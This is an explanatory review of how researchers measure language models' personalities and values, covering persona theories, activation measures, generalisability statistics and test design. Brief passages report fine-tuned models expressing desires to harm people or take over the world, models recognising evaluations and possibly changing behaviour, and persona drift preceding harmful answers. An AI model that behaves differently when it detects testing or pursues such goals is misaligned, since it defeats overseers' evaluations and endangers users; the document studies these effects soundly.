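Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough for an example. Let the low end be (0, 0), the high end (4, 2) and the neutral average (2, 1). Then

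c = (2 × 4 + 1 × 2) / (4² + 2²) = 10 / 20 = 0.5.

If the judge gives the two ends 20 and 90, the model scores 20 + 0.5 × 70 = 55. If rewording the questions then moves the neutral average to (1, 3), the fraction is still (4 + 6) / 20 = 0.5 and the score is still 55. The activations have changed considerably, but the calculation ignores any movement at right angles to the line.

That helps explain why Ma and colleagues found much more stable scores than with questionnaires, including when they varied the questions and the role-play instructions. Ignoring this movement is an advantage if it is unrelated to the trait. But the researchers' prompts determine the line. If the prompt for high agreeableness also makes a model write longer replies, the line will partly measure length, and the neutral score may be very steady but reflect both agreeableness and length.

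Comparing models is also difficult because the ends of the line depend on how well each model can play a role. Suppose two models both have a c of 0.8. If the judge scores the first model's ends at 20 and 90, its neutral score is 76. If the second model is a weaker actor whose ends score 40 and 60, its neutral score is 56. The first looks far more agreeable, although both are 80% of the way from their own low end to their own high end. Flan-PaLM 540B and Mistral 7B Instruct differed this much in acting ability when Serapio-García and colleagues gave them personalities.

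Ma and colleagues support the method with a mathematical argument. The argument assumes that trait scores change roughly in proportion to small movements along the line, but the distance between a model told to be extremely agreeable and one told to be the opposite may not be small. Outside researchers also can't use the method on models whose developers keep the activations private.

Low variation across prompts is therefore not enough to show that the method measures a trait. As a check, the judge could also score the neutral responses, which the method already generates. If those scores disagreed with the activation scores, researchers could test which better predicted the model's behaviour in new conversations.

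## Is it a mistake to treat a language model as one individual?

Kovač and colleagues think it is a mistake to attribute the results of rating scales, forced choices and activation scores to "the model". They call a language model a "superposition of perspectives", by analogy with a quantum particle, which is in several states at once until a measurement picks out one. A prompt brings out one perspective, along with its values, personality traits, knowledge and abilities. On this view no prompt is neutral, since even the choice of language brings out a perspective. They trace the variety of perspectives to the training text, which comes from many people and communities with different values. Training on human feedback doesn't remove this variety, because the ratings also come from many people.

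### Authors, characters and perspectives

This view builds on two others. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argued that a model predicts text partly by inferring what kind of author would have written it. To illustrate this, Andreas generated a toy encyclopedia of 10,000 articles with ten statements each. A third of its fictional authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and the rest believed both, including statements that contradicted each other. A small neural network then learned to predict the articles without author labels.

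About two thirds of the articles the network wrote each kept to one set of beliefs. Only about 0.2% would have (2 × 0.5¹⁰) if the network had picked statements at random and the two sets had no statements in common. But the network as a whole had no consistent beliefs, because its articles contradicted each other. Andreas concludes that the beliefs belong only to the authors a model imitates.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chatbot to an improvising actor whose character takes shape during the conversation. For example, a chatbot that agrees to think of an object for a game of twenty questions gives answers that fit its earlier ones without settling on an object. If the player gives up, asks for the object and regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits the answers equally well.

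A questionnaire could work the same way. The model may have no settled answer to the thirtieth item until it reaches that item, and then give one that fits the first 29. This would explain why the models that Sandhan and colleagues tested usually answered more consistently within one conversation than across separate ones. Copying earlier answers would have the same effect.

Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a chatbot has no true voice and that it is "role-play all the way down". But their argument concerns base models, and most chatbots that researchers give questionnaires to have also had post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant with a particular voice.

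The concept of a perspective covers more than characters and authors. Kovač and colleagues give the examples of an automatically generated log file and a body of code written by thousands of people, neither of which has an author with a personality. If values belong to characters, the questionnaire in C++ may have had no respondent, whereas if they belong to perspectives, its scores are as legitimate as any others. But the wider concept is harder to refute, because any change in scores can count as a change of perspective.

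### Moving the scores on purpose

If prompts bring out perspectives, it should be possible to ask for a particular one. Kovač and colleagues tested this by telling 16 models to answer as a person who gives "extremely more importance" to certain values, or who has more of a certain trait. They rescaled all the scores to run from 0 to 1 and defined a model's controllability as

C = mean of the targeted scores − mean of the other scores.

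Suppose the prompt asks for self-enhancement, and the model scores 5.5 out of 6 for achievement and 5.0 for power on the PVQ. Rescaling with (score − 1) / 5 gives 0.9 and 0.8. If the other eight values average 2.0, or 0.2 after rescaling, then

C = (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 − 0.2 = 0.65.

The researchers calculated C with each group of values or each trait as the target, then averaged the results. A model that ignores the prompt scores about 0, because a value that is naturally high raises C when it is the target and lowers C when it isn't.

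The best results were 0.68 on the PVQ (the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5), 0.40 on the IPIP inventory (the June version) and 0.28 on the VSM (GPT-4). The VSM figure comes from only ten shufflings of the answer options. Among models tested with the usual 50, the best VSM result was 0.27, from one of Upstage's LLaMA models.

These numbers are easier to judge against 0.5 than against the maximum of 1, because a model gets 0.5 if it gives the targeted trait the top score and leaves everything else at the midpoint (1 − 0.5). By that standard, 0.40 on the IPIP is good, since a model asked to be extraverted has no reason to become disagreeable as well. To reach 0.68 on the PVQ, GPT-3.5 must also have scored the other values below the midpoint, at an average of at most 0.32, or 2.6 on the six-point scale. The VSM may be harder because it isn't obvious what its items measure. For example, a model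 has to give little importance to job security to appear individualist.

GPT-3.5 was also rather insensitive to the degree of importance specified in the prompt. On the PVQ, "slightly more importance" gave a C of 0.49, nearly three quarters of the C for "extremely more importance".

Post-training, which gives a chatbot its usual voice, also seems to make it better at adopting other perspectives on request. The original LLaMA 65B never exceeded 0.09 on the PVQ, while Upstage's fine-tuned version reached 0.52.

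A model can fill in a questionnaire as Sauron when asked, but so can a person, so this ability alone is no argument against treating the model as an individual. Scores that change when nobody has asked for a change, as in the experiments with unrelated text, do count against it. Deliberate changes matter because whoever writes a product's instructions can change the model's profile considerably.

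### The case for a default character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) agree in *The Persona Selection Model* that a network learns to simulate many characters. They argue that post-training then refines one of these, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how a chatbot behaves. They would attribute values to the Assistant but not to the network. They therefore disagree with Kovač and colleagues mainly about whether most ordinary prompts bring out the same character.

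Some of their evidence comes from training that has unexpectedly broad effects. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to simple requests, it also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who slips security holes into code is probably malicious, so the training makes the whole character more malicious. When the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the broader change doesn't occur. The spread from coding to conversation is difficult to explain if the two bring out unrelated perspectives.

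The account has trouble explaining chatbots that contradict themselves. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no, then yes in the next sentence. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to simulate the Assistant and did it badly. That may be right, but the theory becomes hard to test if inconsistent behaviour can always be explained as poor simulation. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how complete the theory is. In its summary of the work, *persona selection model*, Anthropic also raises the possibility that longer and more intensive post-training will make models less like personas.

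### How steady is the Assistant?

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character in the activations of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. The main difference between roles was almost the same in all three models. It ran from fantastical characters to helpful professionals, and the models' default activations lay very close to the professional end. They then drew a line from the average role to the default and used it to measure how close a model was to the Assistant.

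Next, they had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. In Qwen, the further a role had moved the model from the Assistant, the more often the model tended to answer a harmful request in the next turn.

Lu and colleagues found that the content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in how close the model's next reply was to the Assistant persona, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. How close a reply is to the persona therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on how close the previous reply was. They conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" models to the persona.

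These results support the idea that models have a default character in everyday tasks, but they don't show that its values are steady. A model could stay close to the Assistant while changing how it ranks achievement and security. Differences between roles accounted for only about a fifth to a third of the variation in activations during ordinary chats, so a lot can change without affecting the measure of how close the model is to the Assistant.

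### What remains of the Assistant in a role

If the Assistant is the model's default, some of it might remain when the model plays someone else. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemma 3 4B as itself, as four characters including a janitor and a dog, and as the author of a story. The study used a sparse autoencoder, which splits the model's activations into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. Features that bring out Assistant-like behaviour stayed partly active when the model played a character. When it wrote a story, they were absent from the middle and later layers examined. The finding rests on only five features in the middle layer and two in the later one.

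In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B play various characters and judge whether it had written a one-sentence news summary. For distinctive characters such as a pirate or a dragon, the best predictor of the model's answer was how much less uncertain it was about the text as that character than as the Assistant. Replacing the Assistant with another character in this comparison usually gave worse predictions. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that the Assistant serves as a reference point even when the model is playing one of these characters.

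Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of behaviour, in *ANIMASK*. They stopped 40 stories partway through and had six models play the main characters from there. At each of 3,846 decisions, they compared the model's action in character with its action when they removed the persona but kept the character's name, location and memories. Another model sorted the actions into five levels, from giving way to using force or deception.

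In three out of four decisions, the model's action without the persona was already consistent with the persona. The persona demonstrably changed the outcome in fewer than one in five. When the model and the character differed, the model was usually more cautious than the character should have been. Only seven of the 240 continuations ended with a goal achieved. With only five levels, some of the agreement must be chance, and two quite different actions can count as the same.

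When the characters were interviewed during the stories, their answers matched their personas well throughout, but how well they matched didn't predict how much the persona changed a character's decisions. This result matters most for questionnaires because it means a persona can control what a model says about itself while the model's default largely controls what it does. Tolkien characters also drifted towards one shared profile in long chats, which is consistent with the default persisting under the persona.

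### Persons and situations

Psychologists have had a similar debate about people. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel argued that people's behaviour varies too much between situations for broad traits to predict it well. Later researchers developed two ideas of personality that allow for this variation.

In 1995 Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed that people are consistent in how they respond to particular situations. One person may be friendly with colleagues and curt with strangers, while another does the opposite. Both may be equally friendly on average, but each has a stable "if-then" pattern.

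William Fleeson proposed in 2001 that a trait is a distribution of states. An extraverted person is sometimes quiet, but is talkative more often than an introverted person. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) combines these ideas in an equation for behaviour:

Y = τ + s(X) + ε

Here τ is the person's stable level, s(X) is the response to situation X, and ε is noise. According to *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), lasting differences between people typically account for only 20–40% of the variation in Big Five behaviour. Averages are much steadier than single moments. If the share is r, then two averages, each over k randomly chosen occasions, should correlate at

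kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.3, two single occasions correlate at 0.3, but two averages over 20 occasions correlate at 6 / 6.7 ≈ 0.90.

Variation between contexts therefore doesn't prove that a model has no traits. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) concludes that human personality theory doesn't suit models, partly because their scores are so volatile and dependent on context. But people's everyday behaviour also varies with context, so by that standard the theory wouldn't suit it either.

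But Fleeson's percentages describe how people act from moment to moment, whereas people's general descriptions of themselves on questionnaires are fairly stable, even years apart. A model that is bold in a debate and gentle with a grieving user may have a trait in either of the later senses. These theories give less reason to attribute a trait to a model that changes its general description of itself because somebody asked for a joke.

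Models may also fail to vary when they should. *Personas Are Not People* describes a study of Reddit users in which 72–74% of the variation in traits was within persons rather than between them. Language models playing personas did not reproduce the way these traits changed with context.

### What data would show a trait?

To show that language models have a trait in Fleeson's sense, researchers would need to score several models' behaviour in many contexts, split the contexts randomly into two halves, and check whether ranking the models by average score gives the same order in both halves. The experiment by Trhlik and colleagues, with nine models and five writing contexts, comes close to this test, but the models differed so little that their ranking meant hardly anything.

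Showing that a model has an if-then pattern requires several examples of each situation. If a model becomes less assertive with one upset user, it should do so with other upset users too. The pattern should also differ between models, or it describes the situation and not the model. The movement away from the Assistant in therapy-like chats recurred over many conversations, so it meets the first condition. But all three models did it, so it doesn't clearly show a difference between models.

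Models' activations offer a different kind of evidence. The psychologist Gordon Allport held that a trait produces different actions with the same function, such as comforting a friend in one situation and compromising in another. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, looked for a similar pattern in an 8-billion-parameter model. For each Big Five trait, they found a feature that was active much more often in descriptions of high-trait behaviour than in descriptions of low-trait behaviour in the same situations. The conscientiousness feature was active in 347 of 500 high-trait descriptions and 31 of 500 low-trait ones, and rewording the descriptions hardly changed the result. Strengthening or weakening the features shifted the model's choices in a separate set of situations.

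This shows that the model has a general representation of conscientiousness that can affect its behaviour, but not that the model is conscientious. A novelist also needs a general idea of conscientiousness that works across many scenes, and can use it to write both careful and careless characters. To show that the model has the trait, researchers would have to find that the feature stays at a similar level when nobody intervenes.

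### What each view predicts

The views can overlap, but they lead to different expectations about a questionnaire score.

| | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Many perspectives | Unrelated context often changes the model's priorities, even in ordinary chats | Priorities stay the same in a wide range of ordinary chats |
| One default character | Priorities stay the same while the model is close to the Assistant | Priorities change although the model is still close to the Assistant |
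| If-then patterns | The same kind of situation always shifts the score in the same way, and the shifts differ between models | New examples of a situation shift the score in different ways |
| Distribution of states | Single scores vary, but averages over many contexts are stable | Averages over two random sets of contexts disagree |

GPT-3.5's PVQ results from 2023 fit the idea of a default character better than the "superposition" label suggests, since the model's priorities changed a lot only when the context was the joke chat or a programming language. But nobody measured how close the model was to the Assistant in those contexts.

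An experiment on an open model could separate the first two views. Researchers would give the model the PVQ after many different chats on each of several topics, and record its position relative to the Assistant each time. If the model's priorities changed mainly when it moved away from the Assistant, a score from a plain prompt would describe a real default character, with known limits. If they changed just as much while it stayed close, the Assistant would be a consistent manner of speaking without consistent values.

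## What would a claim about a model's general values have to show?

Suppose a model averages 5.2 out of 6 for benevolence on the PVQ. People could use that number to support at least five claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model scored 5.2 on this form | The exact prompts, settings and model version, and several runs |
| It would score about the same on another form of the test | Reworded and reverse-keyed items, reordered options, and a second measure of benevolence |
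| It would score about the same in other contexts | The same items after a sample of conversations, tasks and languages |
| It behaves benevolently | Behaviour in conversations that don't contain the questionnaire |
| It is more benevolent than another model | Both models' scores in the same contexts, and a difference larger than the measurement error |

Evidence for one claim often says little about the next. A model could score 5.2 in every context and still treat its users badly.

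Many psychologists hold that validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of a score, not to the test itself. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) applies this view to AI and adds that two well-supported inferences don't automatically support a conclusion that combines them. For example, GPT-4o's pairwise preferences held up when researchers reworded the questions, and Claude 4.5 Haiku's self-reports predicted its behaviour in new conversations. Both results can be right, but they don't show that any one measure is stable and also predicts behaviour in the same model.

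### Splitting a score into its parts

Generalisability theory can be used to assess claims about how models score in other contexts and how they rank against each other. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book, and Robert Brennan's 2001 textbook is a standard reference. Researchers use it to estimate how far a score from one set of conditions would hold under others they consider equally acceptable. To do this, they test several models in several contexts and split the variance in the scores by source.

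| Source | Meaning | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Lasting differences between models | 0.20 |
| Context | Some contexts raise or lower every model's score | 0.10 |
| Model × context | A context moves some models more than others | 0.10 |
| Residual | Differences between repeated runs, and anything else unexplained | 0.10 |

The context variance doesn't affect a ranking, because it moves all the models together. The other two sources of error do. With one context, the share of the variance that reflects lasting differences between models is

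0.20 / (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50.

Averaging over five contexts divides the error by five:

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.20/5) = 0.20 / 0.24 = 0.83.

If the claim is about the score itself, such as whether benevolence is above 5, the context variance also counts as error. The figures are then 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40 for one context and 0.20 / 0.26 = 0.77 for five.

Repeating the test in the same context helps much less, because it reduces only the residual. Fifty runs in one context would give a ranking coefficient of 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10/50) = 0.66, and more runs could not raise it above 0.67. A study that shuffles the options 50 times but uses one plain prompt can therefore produce a very precise score that ranks models less reliably than single runs in five contexts would.

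Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, uses the same approach to calculate the smallest difference between two models that a test can reliably detect:

1.96 × √(2 × error variance).

In the invented example, this is 1.24 points with one context and 0.55 with five. Two models picked at random would differ by about 0.5 points on average, so even the test with five contexts would miss many real differences.

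The result also depends on which models the researcher compares. Anand analysed 350,000 ratings that AI judges had given to chatbots' answers. Among ten leading models, differences between them explained only 1.9–4.2% of the variance on three of the four sets of questions. If the model variance in the example were 0.05 instead of 0.20, five contexts would give a ranking coefficient of 0.56, and it would take 20 contexts to reach 0.83.

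### Which contexts to sample

A coefficient of 0.83 applies only to contexts like those sampled. If the five contexts were short chats about chess, jokes and similar topics, the result would be weak evidence about long tutoring sessions or news articles in Arabic. A developer who wants to make a claim about a tutoring product should therefore sample real tutoring sessions, including long ones and ones with frustrated students.

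A claim about a single task is easier to support. A newspaper that needs a model only for writing articles doesn't care how it ranks elsewhere, so the model × context variance becomes part of what the newspaper wants to measure. A single run then gives a coefficient of (0.20 + 0.10) / 0.40 = 0.75. Repeated runs raise it further, but the claim still covers only articles.

A study that tests only a few contexts also gives a poor estimate of how much context matters. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates this with simulated data in which three AI raters score students' writing. The estimated variance between the raters' average scores was 0.077, but the plausible range ran from 0.020 to 4.136. A study with only three contexts would have the same difficulty telling a small context effect from a huge one.

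### What averaging cannot fix

Averaging across contexts cancels errors that differ between them. If a model's error is the same in every context, it stays in the average, and the calculation treats it as a lasting difference between models. An uncorrected response bias, for example, adds to the model variance and so inflates the coefficient.

Kishore built an error of this kind into simulated data by making the AI raters favour longer texts. Their combined scores had a reliability of 0.93 and correlated at 0.88 with the average human rating, so they passed the usual checks. But for each standard deviation increase in length, they rose 0.23 points more than the human scores did. The error showed up only when Kishore checked whether length explained the difference between the AI and human scores.

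*Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) bases its case partly on a similar problem with single items. Open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variance in people's answers to one item designed to measure it, but about 6% in a language model's answers, where neuroticism explained almost as much. Asking the model that item in a thousand contexts would give a precise average answer, but the answer would still have little to do with open-mindedness.

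### A test plan

A study meant to support a claim about a model's general values could proceed as follows:

1. Decide which claim to test, and list the contexts it covers, before collecting any data.
2. Use equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items or, on the PVQ, subtract the model's average rating.
3. Shuffle the answer options, and report how often the order changes the answer. *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) proposed that a self-assessment test can be reliable only if the order makes no difference.
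4. Ask the items in several languages, with more than one translation of each, and within several kinds of task.
5. Measure the related behaviour in separate conversations, to avoid priming.
6. Report the spread across contexts as well as the mean, for each value separately.

This need not take more questions than existing studies used. *Stick to your Role!* tested models without personas on five topics, with 50 shufflings and 40 PVQ items, or 10,000 questions per model. The same number of questions would cover 50 contexts with five shufflings each. With the invented variances, that would raise the ranking coefficient from 0.91 to 0.99.

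The spread matters because a mean of 5.2 could come from scores between 5.0 and 5.4 or between 3.5 and 6.0. Many benchmarks don't report anything like it. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Researchers should also test the procedure itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) compares two independent samples from the same model. These should not differ, so any gap between them indicates how much of an apparent change is noise. The samples have to be independent, which is easy to get wrong. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the models at first answered 99.8% of the repeated requests with stored responses, which made the AI judges look perfectly consistent.

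Another setting to vary is whether the model reasons before answering. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model behaved like one trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A test run only with reasoning on would have missed this change, which could affect users of a cheaper version with reasoning off.

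### What a model can do and what it usually does

Benchmarks of knowledge and ability face some of the same problems. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent. Two models can differ clearly on the benchmark's questions but not on the wider set. A claim about the wider set therefore needs more evidence, as does a claim about contexts that a values questionnaire didn't include.

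But ability tests have an advantage, which Cronbach described by distinguishing maximum from typical performance. A test of maximum performance, such as a mathematics exam, measures how well people do at their best. *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008) quotes Cronbach as saying that a test of typical performance investigates "not what the person can do but what he does".

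A model can't solve many new and difficult problems without the ability to do so, whatever its reasons for trying. But to choose the benevolent answer on a questionnaire, it only needs to know which answer is benevolent, and GPT-5 could produce almost any questionnaire score on request. Choosing that answer shows that the model can express benevolence, but not that it usually acts benevolently.

People's ordinary performance can differ from their best performance too. Klehe and Latham had 167 business students rate each other's teamwork during ordinary work and during a five-day period meant to bring out their best. Ability predicted teamwork in both settings, but motivation predicted it only in ordinary work.

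The advantage of ability tests has limits. A wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, because the model may have misread the question or not applied what it can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Context also matters as much for claims about typical performance, such as how often a model gives correct tax advice to confused customers, as it does for claims about values.

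Tasks with correct answers can also reveal a tendency. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to choose the pot with more money but may prefer red to blue. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red could lead to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference would. Researchers can therefore estimate how strong the preference is from the pattern of mistakes, without asking the model to describe itself.

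Ability usually helps more the more of it a model has, but too much or too little of a tendency can cause failure. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each task a band of suitable levels, from l to u, and model the probability of success as

P = A × S(a(θ − l)) × S(a(u − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, S is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and a sets how sharply success falls at the edges. The factor A makes P equal 1 in the middle of the band, and P is about 0.5 at each edge. Estimates of θ from one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks. However, the researchers had used prompts to push the models towards one extreme or the other. The result therefore shows that the method can detect a tendency created by prompts, which may be easier than detecting a weak tendency that is there by default.

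### Do models know they are being tested?

Klehe and Latham also describe three conditions that Paul Sackett and colleagues set for typical performance at work: people don't know that anyone is evaluating them, nobody has told them to do their best, and the observation lasts a long time. A values questionnaire fails the first condition if the model recognises it as a test, and a single form is far too short to meet the third. If a behavioural task replaces the questionnaire, the model may still recognise that it is being evaluated.

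*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models can often tell test transcripts from real use, but how well they seem to do it depends on the method. The choice of model that wrote the real-use transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the results and could change which model ranked highest. Prompts that worked well for one model could leave another performing close to chance.

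Counting how often models mention a test gives much lower figures. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an Anthropic report in which Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being evaluated in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found an extremely low rate in its own tests, but treats this as a lower bound because a model may notice a test without mentioning it.

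It is less clear how much models' behaviour changes when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes conflicting results. When one team altered models' activations to change their awareness of being tested, safety-related behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied by model. When another team added or removed written remarks about being tested, the answers of open reasoning models changed little or not at all. Kaplan also found that training on harmful advice shifted answers to the most test-like questions at least as much as answers to the others.

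If a model recognizes that it is being tested, that doesn't automatically invalidate the result. But a claim about everyday behaviour should rest partly on tasks that closely resemble real use, and researchers should check whether results on those tasks differ from results on obvious tests.

### What three published uses can support

Of the common uses of these questionnaires, safety assessment requires the strongest evidence. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave language models Russian versions of a Big Five questionnaire, a test of dark traits, and questionnaires on anxiety and depression. It uses the personality tests to assess "stable behavioral tendencies" relevant to AI safety, including possible manipulation and deception. The scores are evidence of how the models answer these questionnaires in Russian. Showing that the tendencies are stable would require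 testing the models in other contexts, including situations where they could deceive someone if the claim is about deception.

Claims about a model's general values can easily make it sound worse than the evidence shows. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier study that found elevated Machiavellianism and narcissism in models including GPT-4 and Llama 2, and says this suggests "persistent dark personality patterns". High scores on one occasion can't show persistence, and response bias could have raised them. They could still be a reason to test directly for manipulation, but low scores wouldn't be a reason to skip that test, since the models with the lowest sexism scores tended to write the more biased reference letters.

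To compare products, *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) scored nine model families on five virtues from 0 to 100. Claude scored highest on truthfulness and courage, and GPT on temperance. Some gaps are large enough to take seriously as differences on this questionnaire. For example, GPT scored 82.3 on temperance and Claude 72.6, with margins of error of at most 3.6 and 4.5 points. Claude's lead over Gemini on truthfulness, 86.0 to 82.9, could be noise.

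Claude's scores come from only three runs and GPT's from five. At best, the margins of error show how much the scores would vary if someone repeated the same questionnaire. The results therefore support a claim about some of the larger differences on this questionnaire, but they don't show that a customer who wants a more temperate assistant should choose GPT. The study limits its comparison of the ranges to "this compact instrument". Its published charts also start at 50 instead of 0, which makes the differences look twice as large.

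In the third use, the researcher wants to learn about people, not about the model. Argyle and colleagues (2023), in *Out of One, Many*, gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real survey participants and compared its answers with theirs. They proposed that language models could stand in for particular groups of people in social science. A close match supports using the model to reproduce those groups' answers to those questions. It doesn't show that the model would match people on a new question, where replacing a survey would save the most money.

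*Stick to your Role!* concluded that models from 2023 and early 2024 were poorly suited to simulating personas because the rank order of the simulated characters kept changing. This is a serious problem for research that follows individual simulated people, but less so for a survey that needs only a group average. A researcher who wants to use simulated answers to a new question should therefore ask some real people the same question and compare the results on the figure the study needs, such as the group average or the difference between two groups.
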